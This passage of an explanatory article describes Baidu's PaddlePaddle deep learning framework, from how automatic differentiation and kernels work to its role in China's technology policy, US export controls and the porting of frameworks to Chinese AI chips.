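# Baidu's PaddlePaddle and China's Effort to Reduce Its Dependence on US AI Software

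## What is PaddlePaddle, and what does a deep learning framework do?

PaddlePaddle (in Chinese 飞桨, *Fei Jiang*, "flying paddle") is a deep learning framework from Baidu, the company that runs China's leading search engine. A deep learning framework is software that lets developers describe, train and run neural networks without writing the underlying mathematics or chip code. Baidu built PaddlePaddle for its own products and released it as open source in 2016. The two best-known frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, began at Google and Facebook, and Baidu and Chinese officials now present PaddlePaddle as the domestic alternative. How much independence it can provide depends on which jobs a framework does and which jobs other software and the chip do.

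### From a formula to a chip

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means feeding the formula examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and moving every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. Large models have billions of weights, but a model with only one is enough to show what a framework does.

Suppose the model predicts *wx*, a weight times an input. The weight *w* starts at 2, the input *x* is 3 and the right answer is 5. The prediction is 6, which is 1 too high, so the squared error is 1. To decide which way to move *w*, the developer needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the squared error changes as *w* changes. Calculus gives this as 2(*wx* − 5)*x*, or 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. The gradient is positive, so raising *w* would increase the error and *w* should come down. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 2 −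 0.1 × 6 = 1.4. The prediction becomes 4.2 and the squared error falls to 0.64. Another round gives *w* = 1.88 and a squared error of about 0.41. Further rounds bring *w* closer to the exact answer, 5/3.

In PaddlePaddle the gradient calculation takes five lines:

```python
import paddle
w = paddle.to_tensor(2.0, stop_gradient=False)
x = paddle.to_tensor(3.0)
loss = (w * x - 5.0) ** 2
loss.backward()   # w.grad is now 6
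```

The commands that a framework offers, such as `to_tensor` and `backward`, make up its API (application programming interface). The developer has used them to define the model and the measure of error without writing out any calculus or specifying a chip.

For the fourth line, the framework builds a computational graph. Each node is an operator, which performs one basic computation. The three operators here are multiplication, subtraction and squaring. The links between them carry tensors, which are arrays of numbers or, as here, single numbers. Baidu's engineers used almost the same example in PaddlePaddle's design notes, where a program that multiplies *X* by *W* becomes a block of three operators: one reads *X*, one assigns *W* and one multiplies them.

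The fifth line starts automatic differentiation. The framework has a stored rule for the derivative of each operator, and it works backward through the graph, multiplying these derivatives together. Squaring contributes 2 × 1 = 2, subtraction contributes 1, and multiplication contributes the value of *x*, which is 3. The product is 6, as before. This backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, so training takes more memory than running a model. Automatic differentiation also saves developers a great deal of work. The *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)*, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, reports that developers using the tools of the early 2000s wrote the backward pass by hand, designed their own routines for updating the weights, and had no support for graphics chips (GPUs).

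Each type of chip needs its own routine, called a kernel, to carry out an operation such as multiplication. PaddlePaddle's *Add Fluid Compiler design doc*, from 2018 or earlier, proposed one translator that would turn each operator into a call to a kernel for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and another that would produce calls to MKL, Intel's mathematics library. The developer's program would stay the same in both cases.

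The developer still chooses the data, the model's structure, the measure of error and the step size. In the example, a step size above 1/9 would make the error grow every round, and the framework would run it anyway.

### What lies above and below the framework

The framework sits in the middle of a stack. A translation service that runs on Nvidia hardware might look like this, from the user's end downwards:

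| Layer | What it contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The product that people use | Baidu's translation service |
| Model | The trained network, with its weights | A Chinese–English translation model |
| Framework | The graph, the gradients, the choice of kernels | PaddlePaddle |
| Chip platform | The kernels and the tools for building them | CUDA |
| Chip | The arithmetic | An Nvidia GPU |

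The layers need not come from one country, and PaddlePaddle has run on American chips from the start. At its release it worked with cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, and with Intel's MKL, according to eWeek's *Baidu Open-Sources PaddlePaddle Deep Learning Platform*. Intel reported in a 2019 case study that its staff had helped write more than 10,000 lines of PaddlePaddle's code. Nvidia's *PaddlePaddle Release Notes* describe a monthly bundle of PaddlePaddle with the company's own deep learning libraries. The installation page for PaddlePaddle 3.0.0 lists the CUDA versions that the GPU edition supports.

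A Chinese company that moves from PyTorch to PaddlePaddle but keeps its Nvidia GPUs has replaced one layer and still depends on the two layers beneath it. PaddlePaddle also supports several Chinese chips, but someone has to write or adapt kernels for each one.

### Static and dynamic graphs

Frameworks differ in when they build the graph. With a static graph, the developer describes the whole computation before running it. *TorchProbe* (2023), a paper on testing deep learning compilers, puts Caffe, Theano and early versions of TensorFlow in this group. Having the complete graph in advance allows the framework to rearrange it. For instance, it could fuse the example's three operators into one kernel, so that the chip does not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

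With a dynamic graph, which is PyTorch's approach, each operation runs as soon as the program reaches it, and the framework records the graph along the way. A developer can stop after the multiplication, print the prediction and find the 6. This makes mistakes much easier to find, but it leaves less room for optimisation because the framework has no information about the operators still to come. The usual compromise is to let people write in the dynamic style and then convert the program to a static graph for speed. CAICT notes that TensorFlow 2.0 and MindSpore, from the Chinese company Huawei, both offer this. PaddlePaddle does too.

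### PaddlePaddle from 2012 to 2026

Baidu began using deep learning in 2012, applying neural networks to language and to reading text in images. Baidu's *PaddlePaddle* (2019), a slide deck, dates the first commit (the first code saved to the project's history) to 2013. An early use was predicting which search advertisements people would click on. Models for this task have a huge number of parameters, only a few of which matter for any one user, so Baidu spread them over many machines. By 2019 the company advertised training with 100 billion parameters on hundreds of ordinary processors. The name PaddlePaddle reflects this approach and is a contraction of "PArallel Distributed Deep LEarning".

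When Baidu released the code as open source in 2016, it promoted the framework as simple to use. Xu Wei, who led the development, told eWeek that designing a model with it was "like writing pseudocode", and Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, contrasted it with rivals whose flexibility made them hard to use. The first version was simple because a model was a stack of ready-made layers, much as in Caffe, a framework from the University of California, Berkeley. This design was less convenient when a researcher needed a layer that nobody had made. According to *The Deep Learning Compiler* (2020), a survey of the field, the second version broke the layers into finer operators, using TensorFlow as a reference, which let it express more complex models.

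Baidu released the larger redesign, Fluid, in 2017. In its design document, PaddlePaddle's engineers sorted frameworks into three generations: those that treat a model as a sequence of layers, those that treat it as a graph of operators, and those with "no concept of a model at all", only a program. They placed Fluid and PyTorch in the last group and called Fluid the more extreme. A Fluid program had loops and conditions, like any other program, and blocks, which PaddlePaddle's *Basic Concept* page compares to the braces of C++ or Java.

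Outsiders classified PaddlePaddle differently. *Machine Learning in Python* (2020), another survey, lists it among the static-graph libraries. Both descriptions are partly right. Fluid code looked like a program, but when run, it first produced a complete description of the computation, which a separate component then executed. The static-graph label was more useful to a developer who wanted to print a value halfway through the computation.

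The version numbers after this are easy to misread. In July 2018, Baidu announced a "PaddlePaddle 3.0" in its slides, but that was a label for the platform, including tools such as EasyDL, which trains models for people who do not write code. Fluid only reached 1.0 that November, and the framework's own version 3.0.0 came almost seven years after the July announcement.

In between, the 2.x releases brought PaddlePaddle closer to the way PyTorch users work. By version 2.1.1 it supported both styles of programming, and PaddlePaddle's *2.4.1 Release Note* announces a new architecture for dynamic graphs. Version 2.5 changed how PaddlePaddle stores a single number. It had stored one as a list with one entry, while most other software stores a bare number, and the difference caused errors in people's models. PaddlePaddle's *2.5.0 Release Note* describes the old format as "different from current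 mainstream habits" and reports changes to 376 functions.

Version 3.0.0 appeared on 26 March 2025, according to piwheels' *paddlepaddle* listing, and Baidu announced it on 1 April. The announcement, which survives as Baidu Tech Salon's *PaddlePaddle Framework 3.0 Released*, is mostly about large models. A developer can write a program for one chip and add a few notes on how to divide the data, and the framework works out how to spread the job over many chips. A new compiler fuses operators without hand-written CUDA code. In Baidu's own measurements, which BestHub reproduces, some operators run four times as fast with the compiler, while training as a whole, where a user would notice the difference, speeds up by 27.4%.

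Versions 3.1 and 3.2 followed in June and September 2025, and version 3.3 in January 2026. The most recent release, 3.3.1, came out on 24 March 2026. PyPI Stats' *Parallel Distributed Deep Learning* page still listed it as the latest in July.

The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. Baidu has also built model libraries, development kits and services around the core framework, and PaddlePaddle's project page calls the whole an industrial platform. One of the services, AI Studio, lets people write and train models online. In March 2026, PaddlePaddle's account on the code-hosting site GitHub held 107 repositories. They include PaddleOCR, which reads text in images; PaddleFormers, a library of pretrained language models; and FastDeploy, a tool for running trained language models.

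### What ties a developer to a framework

Developers rarely switch frameworks, even to a free one that does the same job as PyTorch, and the five-line example shows why on a small scale. To request a gradient in PyTorch, a developer creates *w* with `torch.tensor` and sets `requires_grad=True`. The traditional form in PaddlePaddle is `paddle.to_tensor` with `stop_gradient=False`, which means the same thing but uses a different function name and a flag that takes the opposite value.

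Moving a large program from PyTorch to PaddlePaddle means checking every function it calls. Baidu maintains a comparison, PaddlePaddle's *PyTorch 最新 release 与 Paddle develop API 映射表*, that matches PyTorch's functions with their PaddlePaddle equivalents. Its first section covers 383 functions of PyTorch 2.3.0. Fewer than ten are labeled "arguments fully identical", and 14 have no equivalent. Most of the differences are small, such as a renamed argument or an optional extra one. Functions that share a name but work differently are more dangerous than missing ones, because the code may run and give wrong results instead of stopping with an error message. For example, PyTorch's `equal` gives a single yes or no for two whole tensors, whereas PaddlePaddle's `equal` compares them entry by entry. `transpose` also takes its arguments differently in the two frameworks.

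Missing operators create more work. *Deploying Atmospheric and Oceanic AI Models on Chinese Hardware and Framework* (2025) describes moving weather and ocean models from PyTorch to MindSpore. One of the ocean models relied on PyTorch's Fourier functions. MindSpore's operators did not cover everything the models needed, and the researchers had to redesign the models' overall logic. MindSpore is a different framework from PaddlePaddle, but any framework with fewer operators than PyTorch poses the same problem.

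A developer who switched frameworks would leave behind more than code. Trained models are shared in a particular framework's format, and *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) points out that Transformers, Hugging Face's popular library of language models, at first worked only with PyTorch. The developer would also leave behind the old framework's manuals, answered forum questions, colleagues' habits, and the chips for which somebody has already written and tuned the kernels.

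All of these grow with the number of users, so a framework becomes more useful to each person as more people use it (a network effect). When a researcher publishes code in one framework, others who want to build on that code pick the same one. A chip maker with limited staff writes kernels for the most popular framework first, which gives newcomers another reason to choose it. The history of the field fits this pattern. In 2019 the team behind Chainer, a Japanese framework, moved to PyTorch, and Microsoft stopped active development of its own framework, CNTK, according to CAICT. But a framework can still lose its lead, as Theano and Caffe did despite having users, libraries and tutorials before TensorFlow and PyTorch existed.

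Switching frameworks may also be getting easier. *Towards Migrating Neural Network Implementations* (2025) presents a tool that converted five networks between PyTorch and TensorFlow, with equivalent behaviour on four standard datasets. Five networks is a small sample, and the tool does not yet convert the code that tests them. *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning* (2026) uses language models to translate PyTorch code into JAX, another Google framework. It checks the result against recorded outputs of the original, because language models on their own still make mistakes with details such as the order in which each framework stores an image's dimensions.

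Baidu has taken the more direct route of making PaddlePaddle resemble PyTorch. PaddlePaddle's *3.1 Release Note*, a page that now describes version 3.2, lists dozens of new functions and alternative names that match "industry practices", including `paddle.tensor` and `requires_grad`. Version 3.2 can also read Safetensors, a common file format for trained weights, and version 3.2.2 added support for loading Hugging Face's model files. According to a task list from PaddlePaddle's maintainers, developers can now convert code that uses any of more than 500 important functions just by changing the prefix `torch.` to `paddle.`. Many functions remain, and the maintainers are asking volunteers to help with them. These changes make PaddlePaddle easier to try but also easier to leave, since code that follows PyTorch's conventions can move back just as easily. They also mean that PyTorch's developers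 largely decide the conventions PaddlePaddle follows.

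## How did PaddlePaddle come to be presented as China's alternative to TensorFlow and PyTorch?

Baidu released PaddlePaddle in 2016 as an easy-to-use tool for programmers. By January 2019 the company was describing it in national terms, and in 2021 Beijing's city government called it "self-developed, controllable". Over the same years, the Chinese government began to call for software of this kind in its national plans, but only in general terms. None of the plans' passages on AI software mentions PaddlePaddle.

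### From an easy tool to a national one

When Baidu (2016) announced PaddlePaddle on 1 September 2016, it offered the software to "the deep learning community" at large and did not mention foreign dependence. It suggested that programmers might use PaddlePaddle in fields such as health care and finance. Andrew Ng called rival platforms "a great boon to researchers" and criticised them only for being hard to use. The announcement also quoted Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who worked at OpenAI as well, on the value of sharing frameworks with everyone. Baidu even listed Intel's and Nvidia's mathematics libraries among the product's strengths.

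Baidu presented PaddlePaddle in national terms in a January 2019 slide deck, *Recent Advances of PaddlePaddle*. Under the heading "Widely Recognized by the Government and Industry", it linked the framework to a national engineering laboratory for deep learning, a research centre with state approval. On the same slide, Baidu announced a "Deep Learning National Team", which it said PaddlePaddle had "established" with Chinese universities and research institutes. "National team" is a common label in China for companies and institutes with state backing, but Baidu did not mention any ministry choosing this one. Baidu and the laboratory also ran a course for companies' "Chief AI Architects", which they named after Whampoa, the academy that trained China's revolutionary officers in the 1920s.

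Later in the deck, Baidu called PaddlePaddle "The only Chinese Deep Learning Framework". This was partly an ordinary sales argument, since it appeared in a list of advantages for businesses, next to Chinese documentation and technical support within 24 hours. The message was not only for Chinese audiences, since Xi Chen (2019) of Baidu gave the talk in Silicon Valley, at a conference run by Nvidia. The claim was soon out of date. Huawei released MindSpore in 2020, and by January 2022 CAICT could list five Chinese frameworks on GitHub.

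Baidu unveiled PaddlePaddle's Chinese name, Fei Jiang, in April 2019, according to Intel. Huanqiu's *百度王海峰:深度学习框架是智能时代的操作系统* (2019) reports that in June, Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, argued at a software fair that each industrial revolution had spread through a general-purpose technology, first machinery, then electricity, then computing. He said deep learning was general in the same way and that frameworks had helped it spread. He called frameworks "the operating system of the intelligent era" because they connected to chips below and applications above. His example was PaddlePaddle, which he presented as the only complete open-source framework in China.

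A later article on Huanqiu, the website of the state-run *Global Times*, repeated the line about operating systems and added that PaddlePaddle was 自主可控, "self-reliant and controllable", the official phrase for technology that foreign suppliers or governments cannot withhold. The article covered the 21 new features that Baidu had announced at its developer conference on 5 November 2019. Baidu's own English account of the conference, which Synced (2019) published ten days later, instead introduces PaddlePaddle as a "comprehensive, powerful, and easy-to-use deep learning platform" for "developers of all skill levels". The Chinese article also praised ease of use, so the new pitch had not replaced the older one. Two articles are too few to show that Baidu planned separate messages for readers at home and abroad.

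Baidu's "National Team" slide came four months before the United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, so the listing cannot have started the change in how PaddlePaddle was presented, although it may have strengthened the language. The earlier US penalties on the telecoms company ZTE, in 2018, could have played a part.

In February 2021, Beijing's economy and information technology bureau was reported to have recognised PaddlePaddle as the city's first platform for applying AI in industry. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Launches First Industrial Platform for AI Innovation and Application* (2021), published on an official website and taken from the newspaper *Beijing Daily*, described it as China's first "self-developed, controllable, open-source deep learning platform" of industrial grade. The city planned to use PaddlePaddle to give local companies computing power and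 tools. The article also reported that PaddlePaddle had surpassed foreign platforms on "a number of technical and ecological indicators", but did not name the indicators.

"Self-developed" is fair in the sense that Baidu started the project and runs it, but less fair if it suggests that China built the software alone, because Intel's staff wrote some of the code and Baidu's engineers used TensorFlow as a reference for the second version. "Controllable" applies to the framework but not to the Nvidia chips on which many people run it. Beijing's city government also had a local reason to be generous, because Baidu is based in the city.

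The national engineering laboratory was not impartial either. Its status came from the state, but Baidu's executives helped to run it. Huanqiu's *2020世界人工智能大会 百度吴甜解析飞桨与产业的结合创新* (2020), a report on a conference in Shanghai, introduces the speaker, Wu Tian, as both a vice-president of Baidu and the laboratory's deputy director.

### What the national plans ask for

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its plan for AI in July 2017, when PaddlePaddle had been open source for less than a year. *Full Translation* (2017), from DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, shows that frameworks played a small part in the plan. The council admitted that China lacked "major original results" in a long list of areas, which began with basic theory, had high-end chips in the middle, and ended with "software and interfaces".

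The 2017 AI plan also made open source one of its four basic principles. The council wanted companies, universities and the military to share their work, and China to take part in research worldwide. The plan did not present open source as a way to replace American software.

In the passage closest to describing PaddlePaddle, the council called for open-source platforms with "unified computing frameworks" for several kinds of AI, including logical reasoning, statistics and deep learning. A deep learning framework handles only the last of these. Elsewhere the council listed "AI operating systems" as a research topic, but it grouped them with chips and did not define them. Neither passage mentions PaddlePaddle, so reading either as a request for it goes beyond the text.

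The industry ministry was more specific in December 2017. Its action plan for 2018 to 2020, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), promises support for "AI development frameworks, algorithm libraries, and toolsets". The ministry set two targets for 2020:

- Open-source platforms for training models in data centres should work with large clusters of machines, various kinds of hardware and various algorithms.
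- Open-source platforms for phones and other devices should be lightweight, modular and reliable.

These targets are loose compared with others in the same document, which required a data-centre chip to reach 128 trillion operations a second and face recognition to detect more than 97% of faces in difficult scenes. The ministry gave no numbers for frameworks. It didn't specify how many developers should use a Chinese framework or stop using a foreign one, so Baidu could meet the targets without winning users from TensorFlow. By January 2019 Baidu could plausibly claim to have met much of the target for data centres, since its slides advertised training across hundreds of machines and support for several types of processor.

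Deep learning frameworks entered China's main planning document in March 2021, a month after Beijing's announcement. CSET's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, includes AI in a table of seven frontier fields. There, the planners promised to develop dedicated chips and to "construct open-source algorithm platforms such as deep learning frameworks". The promise is half a sentence long and has no target, but it put frameworks beside chips as something China should build, and Chinese framework developers could now cite the five-year plan.

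The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, no longer mentions deep learning frameworks in its parts on science and technology or digital development, according to the translation by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform (*Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*). In the item on AI, the planners now ask for "high-performance AI chips and highly available basic software stacks". They also promise "unconventional measures" for a short list of technologies that includes "basic software", integrated circuits and machine tools. In the chapter on computing, they call for an "independent, controllable, and coordinated hardware–software ecosystem".

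The treatment of open source has changed less. In the 14th plan's chapter on the digital economy, the planners had already promised to support open-source communities and improve the legal rules for open source. In 2026 they promised to strengthen the "open-source ecosystem" and its supporting mechanisms, and to help develop open-source technology and communities around the world. The last promise is part of "AI+", a government programme to spread AI through the economy. Most of the plan's AI+ section is about uses, such as intelligent tutors and better forecasts for power grids, and little of it is about the underlying software.

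Paul Triolo, one of the analysts in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), attributes much of the new plan's sharper tone to events since the previous plan. The 14th plan predated the large US export controls on chips, which began in 2022, and the boom in generative AI. Triolo sees the new plan as an attempt to build a "sovereign digital stack" of chips, software, data and applications. Martin Chorzempa, another contributor, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in 2021, and reads it as an effort to develop inputs that do not depend on the United States.

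If they are right, frameworks are probably no longer named because they now fall under a larger category, not because they have been demoted. A "software stack" for AI would include a framework, along with the compilers, kernels and drivers beneath it, but the planners do not define the term, so this is an inference. The planners may instead have considered the job of building a framework finished and moved on to the layers where China was weaker. Chinese engineers do not think the wider software problem is solved. *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still lists high-end software among the areas where others have leverage over China.

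### A category, not a product

A national plan that calls for deep learning frameworks can raise the standing of every Chinese framework, including those that compete with Baidu's, without endorsing PaddlePaddle in particular. This is partly because the 2017 AI plan sets out a "market-dominant" principle, under which companies are supposed to choose the technical route while the government provides guidance and support.

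Other bodies chose which product to use, and their choices differed. Beijing's economy bureau picked PaddlePaddle. Elsewhere, local governments were building public AI computing centres, and CAICT reported in 2022 that MindSpore had become the main choice for centres that used Chinese frameworks. CAICT itself advised large and medium-sized cities to use "high-quality AI frameworks such as MindSpore". The Education Ministry worked with both frameworks' developers. It set up a teaching programme with Huawei, and Baidu supported its projects for cooperation between universities and industry.

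By 2022 PaddlePaddle had a city government's endorsement and a well-connected developer, but it was not the only framework that officials favoured. Huawei could make the same case for MindSpore, and the 2026 plan's emphasis on coordinating hardware with software suits MindSpore at least as well, because Huawei designs the Ascend chips it runs on. Baidu can make a similar argument because it has its own AI chip, Kunlun.

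### Are frameworks the operating systems of AI?

Wang Haifeng's 2019 comparison became the central argument of CAICT's February 2022 white paper on frameworks. Baidu had an obvious commercial interest in the comparison, but CAICT explained it more fully and gave it official weight.

CAICT compares AI frameworks to the operating systems of personal computers and phones. An operating system connects the hardware to the applications, which gives it influence over both. In CAICT's account, operating systems also became tied to particular chips, which produced two stable pairings: Windows with Intel, and Android and iOS with the chip designs of the British company Arm. Because a framework occupies the same position in AI, CAICT expects the pairing of framework and chip to determine the industry's main technical route "to a certain extent". Work on frameworks should then also help the makers of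 chips, systems and applications.

The comparison with operating systems matters to Chinese policymakers because China makes most of the world's computers and phones, yet American companies control the leading operating systems. If frameworks come to play a similar role in AI, China has a chance to avoid the same dependence, but only if it acts before the new pairings become fixed.

The comparison to an operating system fits chip makers well. A new processor is of little use to AI developers until it works with a framework they know, just as a new computer is of little use without an operating system. CAICT counts 31 types of chips and chip designs that PaddlePaddle supported or was being adapted to support. A small Chinese chip company may find it easier to do this work with Baidu than with an American team that has no particular reason to help. This is an advantage of a domestic framework,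 even if most developers prefer a foreign one.

The comparison to an operating system works less well as an account of control. An operating system manages the whole machine, and a computer usually runs one at a time. A framework is a library that runs on top of Windows or Linux. A developer can install PyTorch and PaddlePaddle on the same laptop, use both, and move some trained models between them. CAICT advises researchers to develop models "under multiple mainstream AI frameworks", which suggests that choosing one does not mean giving up the others.

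TensorFlow and PyTorch are also easier to copy than Windows. Microsoft keeps the code of Windows secret and decides who may have a licence, whereas Google and Facebook published the code of TensorFlow and PyTorch. Anyone who has downloaded that code can keep it, change it and pass it on, so a Chinese company could start its own version of PyTorch at any time.

The example of Android weakens this objection. Its core is also open source, and phone makers are free to build on it, but many customers outside China want Google's app store and services, which are not part of the open code. PyTorch may be similar, because a copy would include the code but not the continuing work of the people who maintain it, the developers who add libraries and the chip makers who tune their products for each new release.

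Frameworks have also been replaced much more quickly than operating systems. Windows has led on personal computers since the early 1990s, whereas Theano, Caffe, CNTK and Chainer had all lost their place by the end of 2019. This turnover suggests that a newcomer such as PaddlePaddle could displace a leader, but it also weakens the warning that whoever wins early will control the industry for decades.

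The tie between software and chips is central to CAICT's argument, but it lies mostly in CUDA, a layer below frameworks such as PyTorch and PaddlePaddle. Nvidia owns CUDA, which runs on Nvidia's hardware and is the closest equivalent in AI to Windows on Intel. Switching from PyTorch to PaddlePaddle does not remove the dependence on CUDA and Nvidia chips.

CAICT also recommends that the industry agree on standard operator interfaces, so that chip makers can write to one specification and developers can move their work between platforms. If that succeeded, the choice of framework would matter less to chip makers, and frameworks would look less like operating systems than they do now.

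## Could the United States cut China off, and what did export controls change?

The case for a Chinese framework rests partly on the fear that the United States could cut off access to American ones. In April 2018, the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE relied on American chips, and within weeks it had halted its main operations. The US lifted the ban that July. In the autumn, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned the standing committee of China's legislature that the country's AI industry could face a crisis like ZTE's unless it built its own foundational technology.

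DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* (2019) describes the fear of being cut off as widespread among Chinese AI researchers. A post on DeepTech, a popular AI news account on WeChat, called TensorFlow and other American open-source frameworks "traps" that could "suffocate" China's AI development. The writer asked whether Chinese AI companies would be next to suffer from export bans.

Huawei's case, in May 2019, was closer to what DeepTech's writer had in mind, because it involved open-source software. The US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, and Google stopped supporting its mobile services on new Huawei phones. But the listing did not cover the open-source part of Android, as inno3's *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)* (2026) points out, and Huawei kept using it without Google's services.

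People in the Chinese AI industry disagreed about whether frameworks were at risk. In late 2019, Tony Han, chief executive of the self-driving company WeRide, told the South China Morning Post for its article *China's reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions* that "it's not right to say this is US technology". People around the world contributed to TensorFlow and PyTorch, he said, and anyone who followed the licence could use them. He thought Chinese engineers should spend their time on harder problems. Miles Wen, who ran the AI start-up Fano Labs, took a middle position, saying a domestic framework was worth having "even if it's done just as an insurance policy".

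Han was right about the code but left out the people who maintained it, many of whom worked for Google and Facebook. Wen's argument holds even if a cut-off is unlikely, as long as a spare framework is affordable. But a spare framework helps only if companies can move to it quickly, and Kelvin Wang, an AI scientist who had worked on PaddlePaddle, told the same newspaper that they would need time to switch. PaddlePaddle would therefore work best as a backup if many developers already used it before the emergency, and they would have to put up with its disadvantages in the meantime.

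### What US law exempts

Most US controls on civilian technology are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software counts as published once someone has made it available "to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on a public website. With a few exceptions, published software is not subject to the EAR, so nobody needs an EAR licence to send it to China, even to a company on the Entity List. Huawei, which is on the list, can therefore download PyTorch.

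The exceptions cover some encryption software and files that direct a machine to make gun parts, but not deep learning frameworks. The exemption does not depend on who wrote the code, so PyTorch would qualify even if all its contributors were American. Han's conclusion about access was therefore correct, but the legal reason for it is different from the one he gave.

The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* applies the exemption to ready-to-run programs as well as source code. The foundation has housed PyTorch since 2022, so it has an interest in reassuring users, but its reading follows the regulation closely. inno3 explains that the exemption covers only the version developers have made public, so a private branch of the same project stays under the EAR. The Linux Foundation adds that a company that builds a closed product on open code must check that product separately.

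US officials have continued to exempt published material even when they controlled AI software directly. A January 2020 control on certain neural-network software for analysing maps and satellite images did not cover published open-source code. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of some closed AI models, but not those of models whose weights were public. BIS never enforced that rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

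The exemption is less secure than this history may suggest, because it is a regulation and BIS can amend it. In October 2025, during a dispute over Chinese controls on rare earths, President Trump threatened export controls on "any and all critical software", as Trivium China's *Trump threatens controls on "all critical software"* (2025) reports. The exemption was still in force in August 2026. BIS's new chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), amends the same part of the regulations, but its summary lists no change for published software.

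In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also issued a rule extending the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule would affect more companies, but it would not bring published code under the EAR. The law can change quickly, however, because BIS states in the notice that it can make such changes without consulting the public first.

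A ban on exporting published code would probably be challenged in court, since US federal courts treated source code as constitutionally protected speech in two encryption cases, in 1999 and 2000. Chinese developers would also keep the versions they had already downloaded, so a ban would hurt them gradually, as they missed later security fixes and support for new chips.

### What could still be restricted

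The exemption for published code leaves several other things that the US government or an American company could withhold:

- Hosted services, such as training a model on an American company's cloud, depend on the provider's continued permission and on its access to chips.
- Company support includes engineers' help with a difficult model or a new chip. Google's treatment of Huawei shows how much a customer can lose without losing any code.
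- Accounts and official roles can disappear too. In October 2024 the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, removed eleven Russian developers from their list of maintainers, and the Linux Foundation later connected this with US sanctions. The Russians could still copy the code, but they had lost their formal part in running the project.
- Closed software remains under its owner's control, and CUDA is the most important example for AI.

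The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* gives free downloads as a common example of publicly available software, so a program can fall outside the EAR even when its source code is secret. Whether CUDA does would depend on matters such as the limits Nvidia's licence places on redistribution. Either way, Nvidia can change the terms for new versions, and outsiders cannot take over development as they could with PyTorch. CUDA is also of little use without Nvidia's chips, whose export the US government does control.

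### From frameworks to chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, along with some of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits. A year later the department changed the limits to cover those chips too, and in December 2024 it extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

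The United States loosened its controls in January 2026, when it began to consider applications to export the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, case by case. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports, partly to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping chips of the H200's generation to China.

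Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad, but the rule that took effect two days later restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt.

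These controls made chips the bottleneck. In 2019 DeepTech's writer worried about losing TensorFlow, but since 2022 Chinese developers have been able to download any American framework and often could not buy the best chips to run it on. Chinese chips fill part of the gap. According to figures from the research firm IDC, repeated in 快科技's *百度昆仑芯M100首次展出* (2026), about 4 million AI accelerator cards (boards that carry AI chips) shipped in China in 2025. Chinese companies supplied about 1.65 million of them, or 41%, including 812,000 from Huawei and about 116,000 from Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin. The article is a repost on a self-publishing platform, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

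A Chinese chip needs its own equivalent of CUDA. Huawei built CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) for its Ascend chips. It includes kernels, a compiler and a library for communication between chips. In August 2025 Huawei said it would make CANN open source, which would let outsiders fix and extend it. But CANN is built for Ascend, so only buyers of Huawei's chips can use it to end their dependence on Nvidia. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU company, has a separate platform called MUSA.

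Companies that move away from CUDA face several incompatible platforms instead of one. A framework can hide many of the differences, so PaddlePaddle can contribute to self-reliance by helping to make Chinese chips usable, even though PyTorch remains free to download. PyTorch can do this too, and Huawei maintains a plug-in that runs it on Ascend, but Baidu has more reason than PyTorch's American developers to help Chinese chip makers.

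### How PaddlePaddle moves to a new chip

PaddlePaddle has a plug-in interface, so a chip maker can add support for its chips without rewriting the framework. The one-weight model, with *w* = 2, *x* = 3, a correct answer of 5 and a gradient of 6, illustrates the work involved.

The chip maker first connects PaddlePaddle to the chip's basic functions. The framework must be able to reserve memory on the chip, copy the input numbers into that memory, start a calculation and detect when it has finished.

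Engineers then write or adapt a kernel for each operator, and more kernels for the backward pass. The example has three operators, but a full framework has hundreds, many of which must handle several number formats. Kernels must be fast as well as correct, and a fast kernel has to suit the chip's memory and the way the chip divides up arithmetic. Code that is fast on one chip may therefore be slow on another.

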